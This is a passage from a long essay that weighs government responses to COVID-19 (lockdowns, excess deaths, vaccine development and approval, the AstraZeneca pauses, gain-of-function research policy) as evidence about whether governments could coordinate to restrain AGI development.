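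Other research makes it doubtful that lockdowns had one typical effect. *Accounting for Global COVID-19 Diffusion Patterns, January-April 2020* (Jinjarak, Ahmed and colleagues) found that interventions slowed the growth in deaths and lowered the peak. But *The impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on SARS-CoV-2 transmission across 130 countries* (Liu, Morgenstern and colleagues) describes earlier evidence on particular measures as inconsistent. *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) estimated that in the first wave the same measures worked better in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland than in Singapore, South Africa and France.

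The harms of lockdowns are hard to add up because they fell on different people. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues reviewed studies from 15 countries in 2023 and found that pupils had lost about 35 percent of a normal school year's learning during the pandemic. Some LessWrong users thought it obvious that the damage to young people's mental health, to the world's poor and to civil liberties outweighed the years of life saved among the old. Others who had lived through the Australian restrictions said they would gladly do so again.

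The argument has also become partisan in the United States, as Wei Dai expected the one about AI to become. Education Next's *Covid Crimes*, a sympathetic review of a book by the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, accuses officials of crushing dissent about school closures and lockdowns. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, critics of the response regretted that the country never held a COVID commission and said views of the pandemic had since become more partisan.

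Whoever is right, governments did not let the virus spread unchecked, although Yudkowsky had expected them to. If lockdowns saved millions of people, most governments got their largest decision of the pandemic roughly right.

A few places largely avoided the choice. According to an article on Econlib, an economics site, Taiwan and Sweden both refused to close schools and restaurants in 2020, and Taiwan did far better than Sweden on health and economic growth. Taiwan's output had fallen by only about 0.1 percent over twelve months.

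### Excess deaths

Official counts of COVID-19 deaths depend on how much a country tests, so excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be expected from earlier years, is a better basis for comparison. In 2022, the COVID-19 Excess Mortality Collaborators published estimates for 2020 and 2021 in *The Lancet*. They combined six models to predict each country's normal deaths and subtracted the result from its registered deaths. For countries without usable death records, they estimated excess mortality with a statistical model.

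One estimate of excess deaths worldwide is 18.2 million, about three times the official count of COVID-19 deaths. This is an annual rate of 120 excess deaths per 100,000 people. The rate was 179 in the United States, 127 in the United Kingdom and about 4 in South Korea. Australia had about 38 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected, probably in part because its restrictions also suppressed flu. New Zealand also had fewer deaths than expected, and Taiwan had close to the normal number. The World Health Organization's worldwide estimate is lower, at 14.9 million, and nobody can know exactly how many people would have died without the pandemic. Small differences between countries therefore mean little, but the difference between Australia and the United States is large, at about 217 deaths per 100,000 people.

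Comparisons of deaths that end in 2021 make the countries that kept the virus out until then look better than they would over a longer period. South Korea registered about 373,000 deaths from all causes in 2022, 17 percent more than in 2021, after the Omicron variant had spread widely. But most Koreans had been vaccinated by then, which was the purpose of delaying the spread.

Czechia, by contrast, did well at first and badly later. It closed its borders and made masks compulsory in March 2020, and had only about 320 COVID-19 deaths by the end of May. It then dropped most of its restrictions and was slow to bring them back. In 2021 it registered about 140,000 deaths from all causes, compared with 112,000 in 2019. Anyone ranking governments in June 2020 could easily have made the mistake of putting Czechia near the top.

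Phillips and colleagues found that most countries that locked down more than once issued each later order at a higher level of cases than the first. The Philippines imposed its first at 19 cases a day, its second at about 560 and its third at about 2,500. Limited early testing must explain part of this rise, since countries tested so little in March 2020 that 19 confirmed cases could hide many more. But Australia's testing also improved, and it issued its first order at 330 cases a day and later ones at 60, 19 and 5. So most governments became less willing to act as they gained experience. A few learned to act sooner, which fits Krakovna's hope that practice improves the reading of warning signs.

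### What predicted the outcome

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a scorecard drawn up by health security specialists, ranked 195 countries by how prepared they were for an epidemic. The United States came first, the United Kingdom second, and New Zealand 35th.

Another group writing in *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, tested such scores on 177 countries, using data up to September 2021. After adjusting for things a government can't quickly change, such as the age of its population, they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted each other, had fewer infections. The group calculated that the world might have had 13 percent fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust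 in government, and 40 percent fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people.

Those figures hold only if trust caused the difference, as the group acknowledged. Trusting countries tend to be less corrupt and better run, and a survey question about trust may just be measuring those qualities. The evidence on preparedness is also unsettled. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 that, once they corrected for unreported deaths and for age, countries with higher scores on the index did have fewer excess deaths, though the United States remained a clear exception.

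That exception matters for AI. The United States had the laboratories, money, plans and experts, and its score on the specialists' scorecard reflected all of them, but the scorecard was much worse at measuring whether the country would use them. A scorecard for AI that lists which governments have an expert institute or a published strategy could easily go wrong in the same way.

### Kulveit's argument from variation

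Differences this large make it hard to call the inadequacy "civilizational". During the pandemic, one LessWrong user argued that civilization was present in every country, so it could hardly explain why the American response was so bad when others were not. Another replied that the thesis concerned particular civilizations, and that America's was inadequate. The first user answered that Yudkowsky meant something much broader, and had to, because he was drawing conclusions about how humanity would handle AI. This seems right, since a thesis only about the United States would need a further argument to support conclusions about the rest of the world.

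Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who said he had seen from the inside how governments make decisions, made the argument more precise in June 2022. In a reply to Christiano's list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he cited Taiwan and guessed that a good early response lay one to two standard deviations from the median. His other examples of mostly sensible early responses were Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland. He concluded that failure wasn't "over-determined", meaning that no deep feature of human institutions had forced governments to fail and that modest changes could have led many of them to do well.

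Kulveit's figure is a guess from experience, and he didn't say how he would measure the quality of a response. If it is right, at most several dozen countries, and perhaps only four or five, responded well at first.

One reply was that countries succeeded because they had experienced SARS, and that no government will have been through an AI equivalent. Many people, including a columnist summarized in KFF Health News' *Viewpoints*, credit Taiwan's record to its earlier failure with SARS, and South Korea had rebuilt its testing system after MERS. But Australia, New Zealand, Iceland and Czechia never had a serious SARS outbreak, while Canada did and was not among the most successful countries in 2020. A sceptic could reply that the first three are islands and that Czechia's success did not last. Norway is then the better example, since it is not an island, had no experience of SARS, and had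 a death rate close to normal in 2020 and 2021.

Kulveit listed five causes: SARS, the well-placed adviser, the balance between trust in institutions and trust in one's neighbours' wisdom, technological capacity, and the ability to do many things quickly. He thought the adviser and the technology could turn out better for AI than they had for COVID-19. He considered SARS irrelevant to AI and thought the other two could turn out better or worse.

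Another user objected that Australia's lockdowns had done it more harm than an uncontrolled pandemic would have. Kulveit answered that he had only been talking about early responses. The reply was that if Australia was going to lock down regardless of the harm, its early success was luck, and that its later conduct showed this. But Australia's lockdowns in early 2021 often lasted less than a week, just long enough to trace the contacts of a handful of cases. This suggests that the government was weighing the harm lockdowns did, at least inside its borders, though for a long time it also stopped most citizens from leaving the country.

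The more damaging reply is that the median government matters more than the best one. If the median government did this badly against a virus, and AI is harder, then a response good enough for AI is further above the median than one good enough for the virus. If it is one standard deviation further on a bell curve, between one government in 44 and one in 740 would manage it, which is about four countries or none. Kulveit thought the median government facing a new crisis copies another government, as Sebhatu and colleagues also found, but he didn't claim that its response would be good. If governments copy each other, the quality of the typical response depends a lot on who moves first.

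### Why variation may help less with AI

Taiwan could control its borders, trace its cases and protect its own people even while other countries failed. This protection was never complete, because one country's outbreak can seed another's. *Global age-structured spatial modeling for emerging infectious diseases like COVID-19* estimates from simulations that the world would have avoided 98 percent of the first year's infections if every country had cut contacts by 70 percent and travel by 90 percent for 120 days, starting a week after its first case. The paper also simulates one country at a time doing nothing, and for thirty countries or territories this significantly raised infections elsewhere. Even so, a country that closed its borders could usually wait for a vaccine.

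If an AGI that escaped human control would be as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, no border would keep it out. One reckless developer would then endanger everybody, including people in the best-governed country. Everyone's safety therefore depends on the worst response among the governments whose companies or laboratories could build AGI. This is why Yudkowsky told Ngo that a world in which only two actors could ever build AGI would be vastly safer, though he still wouldn't have put that world's chance of survival above 50 percent.

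Suppose five governments could each let a developer build AGI, and each has a one-in-six chance of responding well, which is the more generous end of Kulveit's range. With a virus, about a sixth of countries come through safely whatever the others do, but with AGI all five governments must respond well. The chance of that is one in 7,776 if they decide independently and one in six if four of them copy the fifth.

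The conformity that Hanson deplores, and that probably gave many countries lockdowns at the wrong time, would be useful for coordination on AI. But lockdowns were easy to copy because a country that locked down slowed its own epidemic even if its neighbours did nothing. A country that halts AGI development alone bears the whole burden, stays exposed to everyone else's mistakes, and may let a rival take the lead. The spread of lockdowns therefore shows that governments will imitate drastic measures that help them individually, but not that they would restrain themselves for each other's sake. The difference between the two cases is smaller if Salamon is right that nobody benefits from winning a race to a lethal AI.

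Kulveit's argument applies much better to harms that a country can contain on its own, such as AI-assisted fraud or a badly chosen AI system in its hospitals. One government can handle these well even if its neighbours handle them badly, and the neighbours can copy it afterwards.

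## Vaccine development, approval and challenge trials

Closing borders bought time until there was a vaccine, which came sooner than most people expected. In the spring of 2020, American officials hoped for one in 12 to 18 months, which many specialists thought optimistic. The first vaccine to pass a large trial reached the public in under 11 months. Yet when LessWrong users argued in 2022 over Soares's claim that the world is incompetent at nearly everything, one of them listed vaccine development and production among governments' big failures, on the grounds that they could have gone much faster.

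### From the genome to the first authorizations

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | China publishes the genome of the virus | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design of their vaccine | 3 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives it | 66 |
| 15 May | The United States announces Operation Warp Speed | 126 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer start their large final trials | 199 |
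| 9 November | Pfizer announces that its vaccine works | 304 |
| 20 November | Pfizer applies to the FDA | 315 |
| 2 December | Britain authorizes the Pfizer vaccine | 327 |
| 11 December | The FDA authorizes it | 336 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorizes Moderna's | 343 |

Russia registered a COVID-19 vaccine in August 2020 after testing it on 76 people. Vaccines commonly take ten years or more to develop, and the fastest before COVID-19 had been the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s.

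COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly partly because researchers studying MERS had already learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in a stable shape. In the *BMJ* in 2023, Hussain Lalani and colleagues traced $337 million in American public funding for the relevant research before the pandemic. Widespread infection also shortened the trials, since a vaccine trial has to wait until enough participants fall ill. Pfizer enrolled about 43,500 people and gave half of them a placebo. Of the 170 who developed COVID-19, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. With fewer infections, the same trial could have taken years.

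### How Operation Warp Speed worked

Drug companies normally build a factory for a new vaccine only after it has succeeded in trials, because most candidates fail. Waiting limits their losses but delays the vaccine by months or years. The American health and defence departments, which ran Operation Warp Speed together, paid for factories to be built while trials were still under way.

The US government agreed to buy vaccines before trials had shown that they worked. Pfizer's contract was worth $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. The government also gave Moderna about $955 million towards development and trials. Several companies started large-scale manufacturing at public expense while their trials were still running, so the government would bear the loss if a vaccine failed and its doses had to be thrown away.

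Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccine candidates, two from each of three technologies. If each candidate has a one in three chance of working and failures are independent, a government that picks two has a 56 percent chance of at least one success, and one that picks six has a 91 percent chance. Using different technologies makes the failures somewhat more independent. The FDA authorized two of the six in 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, but never authorized the other two.

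The programme had cost about $18 billion by the end of 2020, less than 1 percent of the relief package that Congress had passed in March. It was better at developing vaccines than delivering them. It had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Officials had also talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December, but the states had given fewer than 3 million doses by then. Warp Speed doesn't deserve all the credit for the first vaccine, because Pfizer took no American government money to develop it, although its partner BioNTech had a German government grant.

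Even so, this was the sort of trap that Yudkowsky's book describes. Companies wouldn't build early without a buyer, because ordinary buyers wouldn't commit until there was a product. One government with enough money got everyone out of the trap in a few months. The economists complained that it should have spent far more. Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2021 that enough capacity to vaccinate 3 billion people a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or over $5,800 per course of vaccine, while governments were paying $6 to $40.

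### How many lives the vaccines saved

Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that the vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million. The second estimate is about an eighth of the first, even though it covers a period about four times as long.

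Watson's team simulated how the virus would have spread in 185 countries without vaccines. They counted both people whom the vaccine protected directly and people who escaped infection because others were vaccinated. They assumed that people and governments would have behaved just as they did, relaxing in 2021 even though only prior infection would have given anyone immunity. On that assumption, over 31 million people would have died in a year. Without vaccines, many governments would actually have locked down again, so part of the vaccines' benefit was avoiding further lockdowns.

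Ioannidis's team used a simpler calculation. For each age group, they multiplied the number of people infected after vaccination by the chance that an infection kills and by the share of those deaths the vaccine prevents. They assumed lower fatality rates, and that vaccines prevented 75 percent of deaths before Omicron and 50 percent afterwards. They also counted little benefit from slower transmission, which probably makes their figure too low for 2021, when vaccines did reduce transmission for some months.

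Nobody can observe what would have happened without vaccines, so the gap between the estimates is unlikely to close. But the programme looks worthwhile at either end of the range. Ioannidis and colleagues calculate that one year of life was saved for every 900 doses. At the $19.50 a dose in Pfizer's first American contract, that is about $17,600 per year of life, excluding the cost of giving the injections. British health officials routinely pay more than that for new drugs.

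### The complaint that it took a year

Aaronson (2020) wrote angrily in December that scientists had invented several good vaccines in days or weeks, and that the world then "simply sat on those vaccines for a year" while officials checked off trial phases.

Trials were needed to find out which vaccines worked, because the bad ones took no longer to invent. The German company CureVac also designed an mRNA vaccine against the spike protein in early 2020, and it turned out to be 48 percent effective. Merck abandoned both of its candidates. The University of Queensland gave up on one that made recipients falsely test positive for HIV. In February 2020 experts could guess that some vaccine would work, but not which. Companies also spent most of that year learning to make vaccines in bulk, so there was no warehouse of finished doses waiting for approval during that time.

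The last month before authorization is easier to criticize. Pfizer announced its result on 9 November, and the FDA authorized the vaccine 32 days later. Pfizer waited 11 days to apply because the FDA wanted at least half the participants to have been followed for two months after their second dose. The FDA then took 21 days to review the application and hold a public meeting of its advisers. British regulators had been reviewing the data as they came in, and they finished nine days before the FDA. This comparison is a fair test of inadequacy because a comparable institution did better with the same evidence.

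Blaming the delay for every American death in those weeks exaggerates the harm, because the first shipment contained only about 2.9 million doses. But several thousand nursing home residents were dying of COVID-19 each week, so getting those doses to them nine days sooner could have saved many hundreds of lives.

Supply was far worse outside the rich countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little under half of that. By then fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with around three in four in high-income countries. Rich governments had ordered first and ordered more than they needed, and India, which supplied most of COVAX's early doses, held back exports during its own wave. The United States kept tens of millions of AstraZeneca doses that its regulator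 hadn't authorized. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccinating 40 percent of every country's people by the end of 2021, as the WHO had proposed, would have prevented another 599,300 deaths. Governments served their own voters competently enough but failed to cooperate with each other, and an agreement on AI would depend on that cooperation.

### Challenge trials

A human challenge trial deliberately exposes volunteers to a virus. Pfizer's trial needed tens of thousands of people because fewer than 1 percent of the placebo group fell ill. If a dose of virus reliably infects half of an unvaccinated group, a challenge trial with about 100 volunteers can show within weeks whether a vaccine works very well or hardly at all.

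Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed challenge trials for COVID-19 on 31 March 2020. They argued that young, healthy volunteers who understood the danger could reasonably accept it, as kidney donors accept about a 3 in 10,000 risk of death. They also argued that some volunteers would probably have caught the virus anyway, and that they would get excellent care in a trial. Tens of thousands of people signed up with 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigned for the trials. The WHO published ethical criteria for these trials in May and did not rule them out.

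Opponents of challenge trials pointed out that doctors had no cure to offer if a volunteer became seriously ill. Nobody knew the long-term effects of infection either, so researchers couldn't fully describe the risk, which made volunteers' consent less meaningful. A death could also have discredited the vaccines. The scientific objections were at least as serious. Results from people in their twenties don't show that a vaccine protects people in their eighties, who most needed it. A trial of 100 volunteers also can't reveal a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000, so regulators would have wanted a large safety study anyway. Researchers must also manufacture a pure batch of virus and find the right dose before testing a vaccine.

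Britain eventually ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial. The government announced £33.6 million in funding in October 2020, and researchers exposed the first volunteers to the virus in March 2021, after Britain had authorized three vaccines. They were looking for a suitable dose and did not test a vaccine. Of the 34 people in the main analysis, 18 became infected. None became seriously ill, but most of the infected lost some sense of smell, and a few had not fully recovered it after six months.

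If preparations for a challenge trial had begun in April 2020 and taken as long as they did in Britain, researchers would have infected their first volunteers in September. They would then have needed to settle the dose of virus before testing a vaccine, and by that time Pfizer had its efficacy results. So a challenge trial would probably have saved little time unless somebody had prepared it much faster, and it mattered less than fast manufacturing. The FDA would also still have required two months of safety data.

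But nobody knew in April 2020 that the ordinary trials would finish so quickly, which they did partly because governments failed to control the virus. For a few tens of millions of pounds, a government could have had a challenge virus ready by the autumn without first settling the ethical argument, and decided then whether to use it. This was the kind of cheap precaution Alexander had in mind.

### The AstraZeneca suspensions

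On 11 March 2021 Denmark paused using the AstraZeneca vaccine for two weeks after reports of unusual blood clots, including one in Denmark. Norway and Iceland stopped using it the same day. Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. The head of Italy's medicines agency told a newspaper that this was a political choice, made because other countries had stopped. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and most governments resumed using the vaccine, many with age limits.

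Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly posts on COVID-19 many rationalists relied on, called the suspensions "ludicrously stupid several times over". He wrote that the vaccine did not cause blood clots, that recipients had fewer clots than expected by chance, and that officials who search through enough conditions and age groups will always find something that looks alarming. Even if every reported clot were real and fatal, he argued, the vaccine's benefits would outweigh its risks by multiple orders of magnitude. He thought governments were letting people die to avoid blame.

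Gavi's *Does AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine really cause blood clots?* quotes the company's count of 37 clots among 17 million recipients, a reassuring total when more than 320 a week would be normal. But the comparison proves little, because such a large gap suggests that doctors were not reporting most ordinary clots. It also covers clots in general, whereas the doctors were worried about clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, combined with a low count of platelets, the cells that make blood clot.

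The EMA had expected 1.35 cases of clots in those veins among people under 50 within two weeks of vaccination, and it found 12. If 1.35 was right, the probability of 12 or more by chance is about one in 45 million, so even a search through ten thousand combinations would almost never turn up such a result. The expected figure was uncertain, partly because COVID-19 itself causes clots, but it would have had to be several times too low for chance to explain the 12 cases. Mowshowitz had published minutes before this review came out. When readers pointed him to it, he said that nobody had found a mechanism and that the vaccine would still prevent far more clots than it caused.

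Researchers soon proposed a mechanism, an immune reaction against a protein that platelets release. On 14 April, EMA's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update* (2021) confirmed the clots as a very rare side effect. The same day, Denmark became the first country in the European Union to give up the vaccine altogether (Buttler and Wienberg, *Denmark has dropped AstraZeneca from its vaccine rollout*, 2021).

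### Checking Denmark's calculation

In the 2022 argument about Soares, one user cited Mowshowitz's posts as a reason to reject any suggestion that governments had been partly competent. Another user, who had shared Mowshowitz's post on the clots and been embarrassed by the response, replied that Denmark's official calculation supported stopping the vaccine, but had not had time to check the calculation properly.

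The Danish Health Authority (Sundhedsstyrelsen) published the calculation in *Vedr. fortsat udrulning af COVID-19 vaccine i Danmark uden Vaxzevria®* (2021). Vaxzevria is AstraZeneca's brand name for its vaccine. The calculation compared giving a hypothetical 200,000 people this vaccine at once with having them wait two weeks for another. It assumed that infections would stay at their April level and that a first dose would prevent at least half of hospital admissions. It does not include the death figures below, which are derived from the authority's table of Danes who died within 30 days of a positive test in 2021, assuming the vaccine prevents half of those deaths too.

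| Per 200,000 people | Aged 50–54 | Aged 65–69 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions avoided by not waiting | 13 | 12 |
| Intensive care admissions avoided | Fewer than 1 | About 1 |
| COVID-19 deaths avoided | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Clots in the brain's veins caused by the vaccine | 5 | 5 |
| Deaths from those clots, if 20–40 percent are fatal | 1–2 | 1–2 |

On these numbers, the vaccine would kill more people in their early fifties than it saved, and roughly as many people in their late sixties as it saved. The benefit is nowhere near orders of magnitude larger than the harm in either group.

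But the authority's case has weaknesses. Its final comparison weighed the 5 clots against intensive care admissions and omitted the dozen or so ordinary admissions. It also counted a delay for only 200,000 people, although it estimated in the same document that the whole population would be delayed by about two weeks. Anyone who took the AstraZeneca vaccine would have freed a dose of another vaccine for someone further back in the queue. Most people further back were young and very unlikely to die, but counting them would increase the number of admissions the vaccine would have prevented.

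The two vaccination schedules that the authority compared also rest on different assumptions. The one without AstraZeneca assumes that nurses get more doses out of each Pfizer vial and leave a longer gap between injections. As a result, it offers everyone over 50 a vaccine a week earlier than the schedule with AstraZeneca does, even though leaving out AstraZeneca reduces the supply of doses.

The authority also applied one clot rate to all ages, because it saw no firm evidence that the risk varied with age. Nine days later the EMA published rates by age, which appear in Sundhedsstyrelsen's *Vedr. brug af COVID-19 Vaccine Janssen® og Vaxzevria® i de danske vaccinationsprogrammer* (2021). People in their sixties had about 1 case per 100,000, less than half the Danish assumption. At that rate, the vaccine's benefits slightly outweigh its risks for people aged 65 to 69.

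So Denmark's decision was defensible for the younger groups, who made up most of those still waiting, and doubtful for older people. A Danish clotting expert quoted in DKNYT's *Eksperter bakker op om dansk AstraZeneca-stop* later called it sensible, since the benefit of continuing had been modest. The decision depended on Denmark having other vaccines and few infections. The Danish Health Authority's director said in its *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* (2021) that he "would not hesitate to use the vaccine" in a violent outbreak. Italy's per-capita death rate from COVID-19 in March was more than 20 times Denmark's in April. At Italy's rate, the vaccine's benefits easily outweigh its risks for anyone over 50, as Mowshowitz thought.

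Mowshowitz's critic also got the timing wrong. Mowshowitz was attacking the March suspensions, but the Danish calculation dates from April. The Danish health authority had paused the vaccine as a precaution. Two weeks into the pause, it stated that nobody had calculated how many admissions and deaths the vaccine could have prevented during it, though it expected the number to be small (Sundhedsstyrelsen, 2021).

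Some defenders of the pauses hoped they would protect public trust, but the results varied by country. Danes remained as willing as before to get vaccinated. In a YouGov poll taken after the pauses, however, most people in France, Germany and Spain thought the AstraZeneca vaccine was unsafe.

Mowshowitz was therefore wrong about the medical fact, which he had stated without any doubt, and wrong about Denmark. He was probably right that pausing did more harm than good in the worst-hit countries. This record is a poor basis for concluding that no government could have had a good reason to pause, and an outsider who wants to use such criticism as evidence about institutions has to check it country by country.

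### Which of these resembles restraining AI

Warp Speed shows that a government can move very fast when it has money, a clear goal and companies that want to do the work. An effort to restrain AI may have the money, but it lacks the other two. Nobody had to persuade Pfizer to make a vaccine, whereas a limit on AGI development would require companies to give up what they most want to do. A government could also use Warp Speed's methods to build AGI sooner, as Yudkowsky feared.

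Advance purchases might work better for safety research, and Britain did model an AI body on its Vaccine Taskforce. But an advance purchase needs a test of success that buyer and seller both accept. Pfizer's vaccine had one in its trial, which counted 8 COVID-19 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Alignment has no such test, since a method that works on today's systems may fail on more capable ones, so a government that promised to pay for a solution might not be able to tell whether it had received one.

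The suspensions look more like restraint. Governments copied each other in halting a new technology within days because of a danger they did not yet understand, and some people died as a result. This is much better evidence for Ngo's lesson than the ban on hospital tests was. Yudkowsky's objections to that example don't apply here, since the technology was new, the danger was real, and Denmark had good alternatives.

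But regulators could stop the vaccine because the law already gave them that power, and they could point to particular patients who had died after receiving it. Most of them also relented within about a week, when the harm from waiting became hard to defend. Denmark could hold out because it could keep vaccinating with Pfizer and Moderna. An AI regulator could likewise withdraw a faulty model while customers switched to a rival's. That would protect those customers but do little to slow the development of AGI, because the rivals would carry on. Halting the whole field would be more like suspending every vaccine at once, which no European government tried.

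## The attempt to restrict gain-of-function research

After the pandemic, governments had an obvious reason to halt gain-of-function research, since some people suspect it caused COVID-19. In October 2022, Nate Soares argued that because governments had failed to ban the research, nobody should expect them to restrain AI after a warning shot.

### Soares's argument

In early 2021 Soares had advised effective altruists to do everything they could to make governments sane about biological risks, because this was a practice run for AI. By October 2022 he thought the practice run had failed. His argument has four steps:

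1. Banning gain-of-function research should be far easier than restraining AI. Governments often pay for it, and few people gain much from it. Companies expect enormous profits from AI, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is murkier and more abstract.
2. COVID-19 was a warning shot that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.
3. People made a valiant effort to use it and achieved "approximately nothing". The world was nowhere near a global ban, and the American government was still funding the research.
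4. If governments can't manage the easier task after a warning shot, they won't manage the harder one after a warning shot.

Soares didn't claim that this settles whether AI will go well. He thought someone could still argue that government help was never necessary. But anyone who thinks it is necessary, and expects a warning shot to produce it, has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than they did in 2021. He had some sympathy for one explanation, that effective altruists had only recently begun to work on pandemic policy and would be more senior by 2041.

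The first step has some support from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. Its *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that this research can be dangerous, but no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. AI companies, by contrast, have paying customers.

### American policy from 2011 to 2024

The dispute over gain-of-function research was more than a decade old when Soares wrote about it. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers then voluntarily halted work on the virus and resumed it in January 2013, a month before the US government published new rules. Stricter policies followed, with a gap between them.

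| Policy | Research it covers | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, October 2014 to December 2017 | Experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful | Federal funding paused |
| Health department framework, 2017 | Proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential | Review before the department pays |
| Law of December 2022 | Research on pathogens with pandemic potential by foreign organizations in countries of concern, such as China | Health department funding banned |
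| Policy of May 2024, due to start in May 2025 | A wider range of pathogens, plus research that others could misuse | Review by institutions and funders |
| Executive order, May 2025 | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research, defined by seven outcomes | Federal funding ends in countries such as China, and stops elsewhere until a new policy exists |
| Policy of July 2026 | The same seven outcomes, for any biological agent | Federal funding ban, with independent review of doubtful cases |

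Ngo was referring to the 2014 pause when he said that opponents of this research once won a ban that didn't last. The pause also depended on officials recognizing the research. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that in mid-2016 a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had doubts about a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but relied on assumptions instead of checking further and let it through. Those who worry about American-funded work in Wuhan usually point to experiments on bat viruses, but those viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19.

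The reform that produced the 2024 policy began in January 2020, too early for the pandemic to have prompted it. The pandemic delayed the reform. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) report that the government's biosecurity advisory board paused its discussions so that members could concentrate on research into the new virus.

COVID-19 then led the board to seek broader review. The existing rules concentrated on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect, which the coronavirus doesn't, so research on similar viruses could have escaped review. In September 2022, a month before Soares's post, the board published a draft that proposed reviewing research on less deadly pathogens too (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). "Approximately nothing" was therefore right about bans but too harsh about regulation, since at least one official body was trying to act on a specific lesson from the pandemic.

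The White House adopted a version of the proposals in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the new rules would require special review for more studies, though they were narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Institutions had a year to prepare.

### The order of May 2025 and what followed

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it, and two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Research institutions had spent months preparing for the policy, but its rules never applied.

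The White House's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took 441. In the meantime, NIH ended its support for gain-of-function research in countries without adequate oversight and suspended that support elsewhere.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment or immunity, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. If research only might have such an outcome, a new independent body must conclude that it falls outside the ban before an agency can fund it. A laboratory that fails to recognize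 and report dangerous results can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

The ban does not cover all research. Universities that receive federal money for life sciences must report their privately funded work too, but institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledged that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The policy also exempts purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a country or organization on the government's list of concerns is involved. It applies once somebody proposes to make the design in a laboratory.

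The government scheduled the review body for October 2026 and agencies' detailed guidance for mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that projects already on hold will stay on hold until the review body and the guidance are both in place. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees, so the system would not be complete in 2026 even if the government kept to its schedule. In October NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases, but SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that the network is not allowed to search for new viruses in wildlife.

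Other governments have mostly relied on licences and guidance. Canada licenses laboratories that handle dangerous human pathogens, regardless of who funds the work, but it already did so before the pandemic. China's biosecurity law, in force since April 2021, requires approval or registration for riskier biotechnology research. The WHO published a non-binding framework for responsible research in 2022. Soares had been asking for a global ban, and none of these measures is a ban.

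### Whether COVID-19 was a warning about this research

In his second step, Soares counts the pandemic as a warning shot, but governments disagreed about what it was a warning of. The CIA judged in January 2025, with low confidence, that the virus was more likely to have come from research than from nature. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence pointed to animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the necessary information. Even a leak would not have to involve gain-of-function research, since a laboratory can leak a virus that it collected in the wild and never altered.

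This dispute explains some of the inaction but doesn't excuse it. If the pandemic caused 18.2 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, as estimated, then even a 10 percent chance that such research caused it implies 1.8 million expected deaths from the research. That seems like enough to justify giving up some experiments of disputed value. Waiting for the dispute to be settled repeats the mistake that Alexander found in the early response to the virus, when officials waited for proof before taking precautions that had little downside.

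The dispute weakens the inference to AI. If an AI system obviously caused a disaster, governments would have a clearer warning than they did in 2020, so their record on gain-of-function research is weaker evidence of how they would respond. But the cause of an AI disaster might be just as ambiguous. The developer could blame a careless customer or a criminal, and a foreign government could refuse to hand over the records.

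### What experts wanted, and how hard anyone tried

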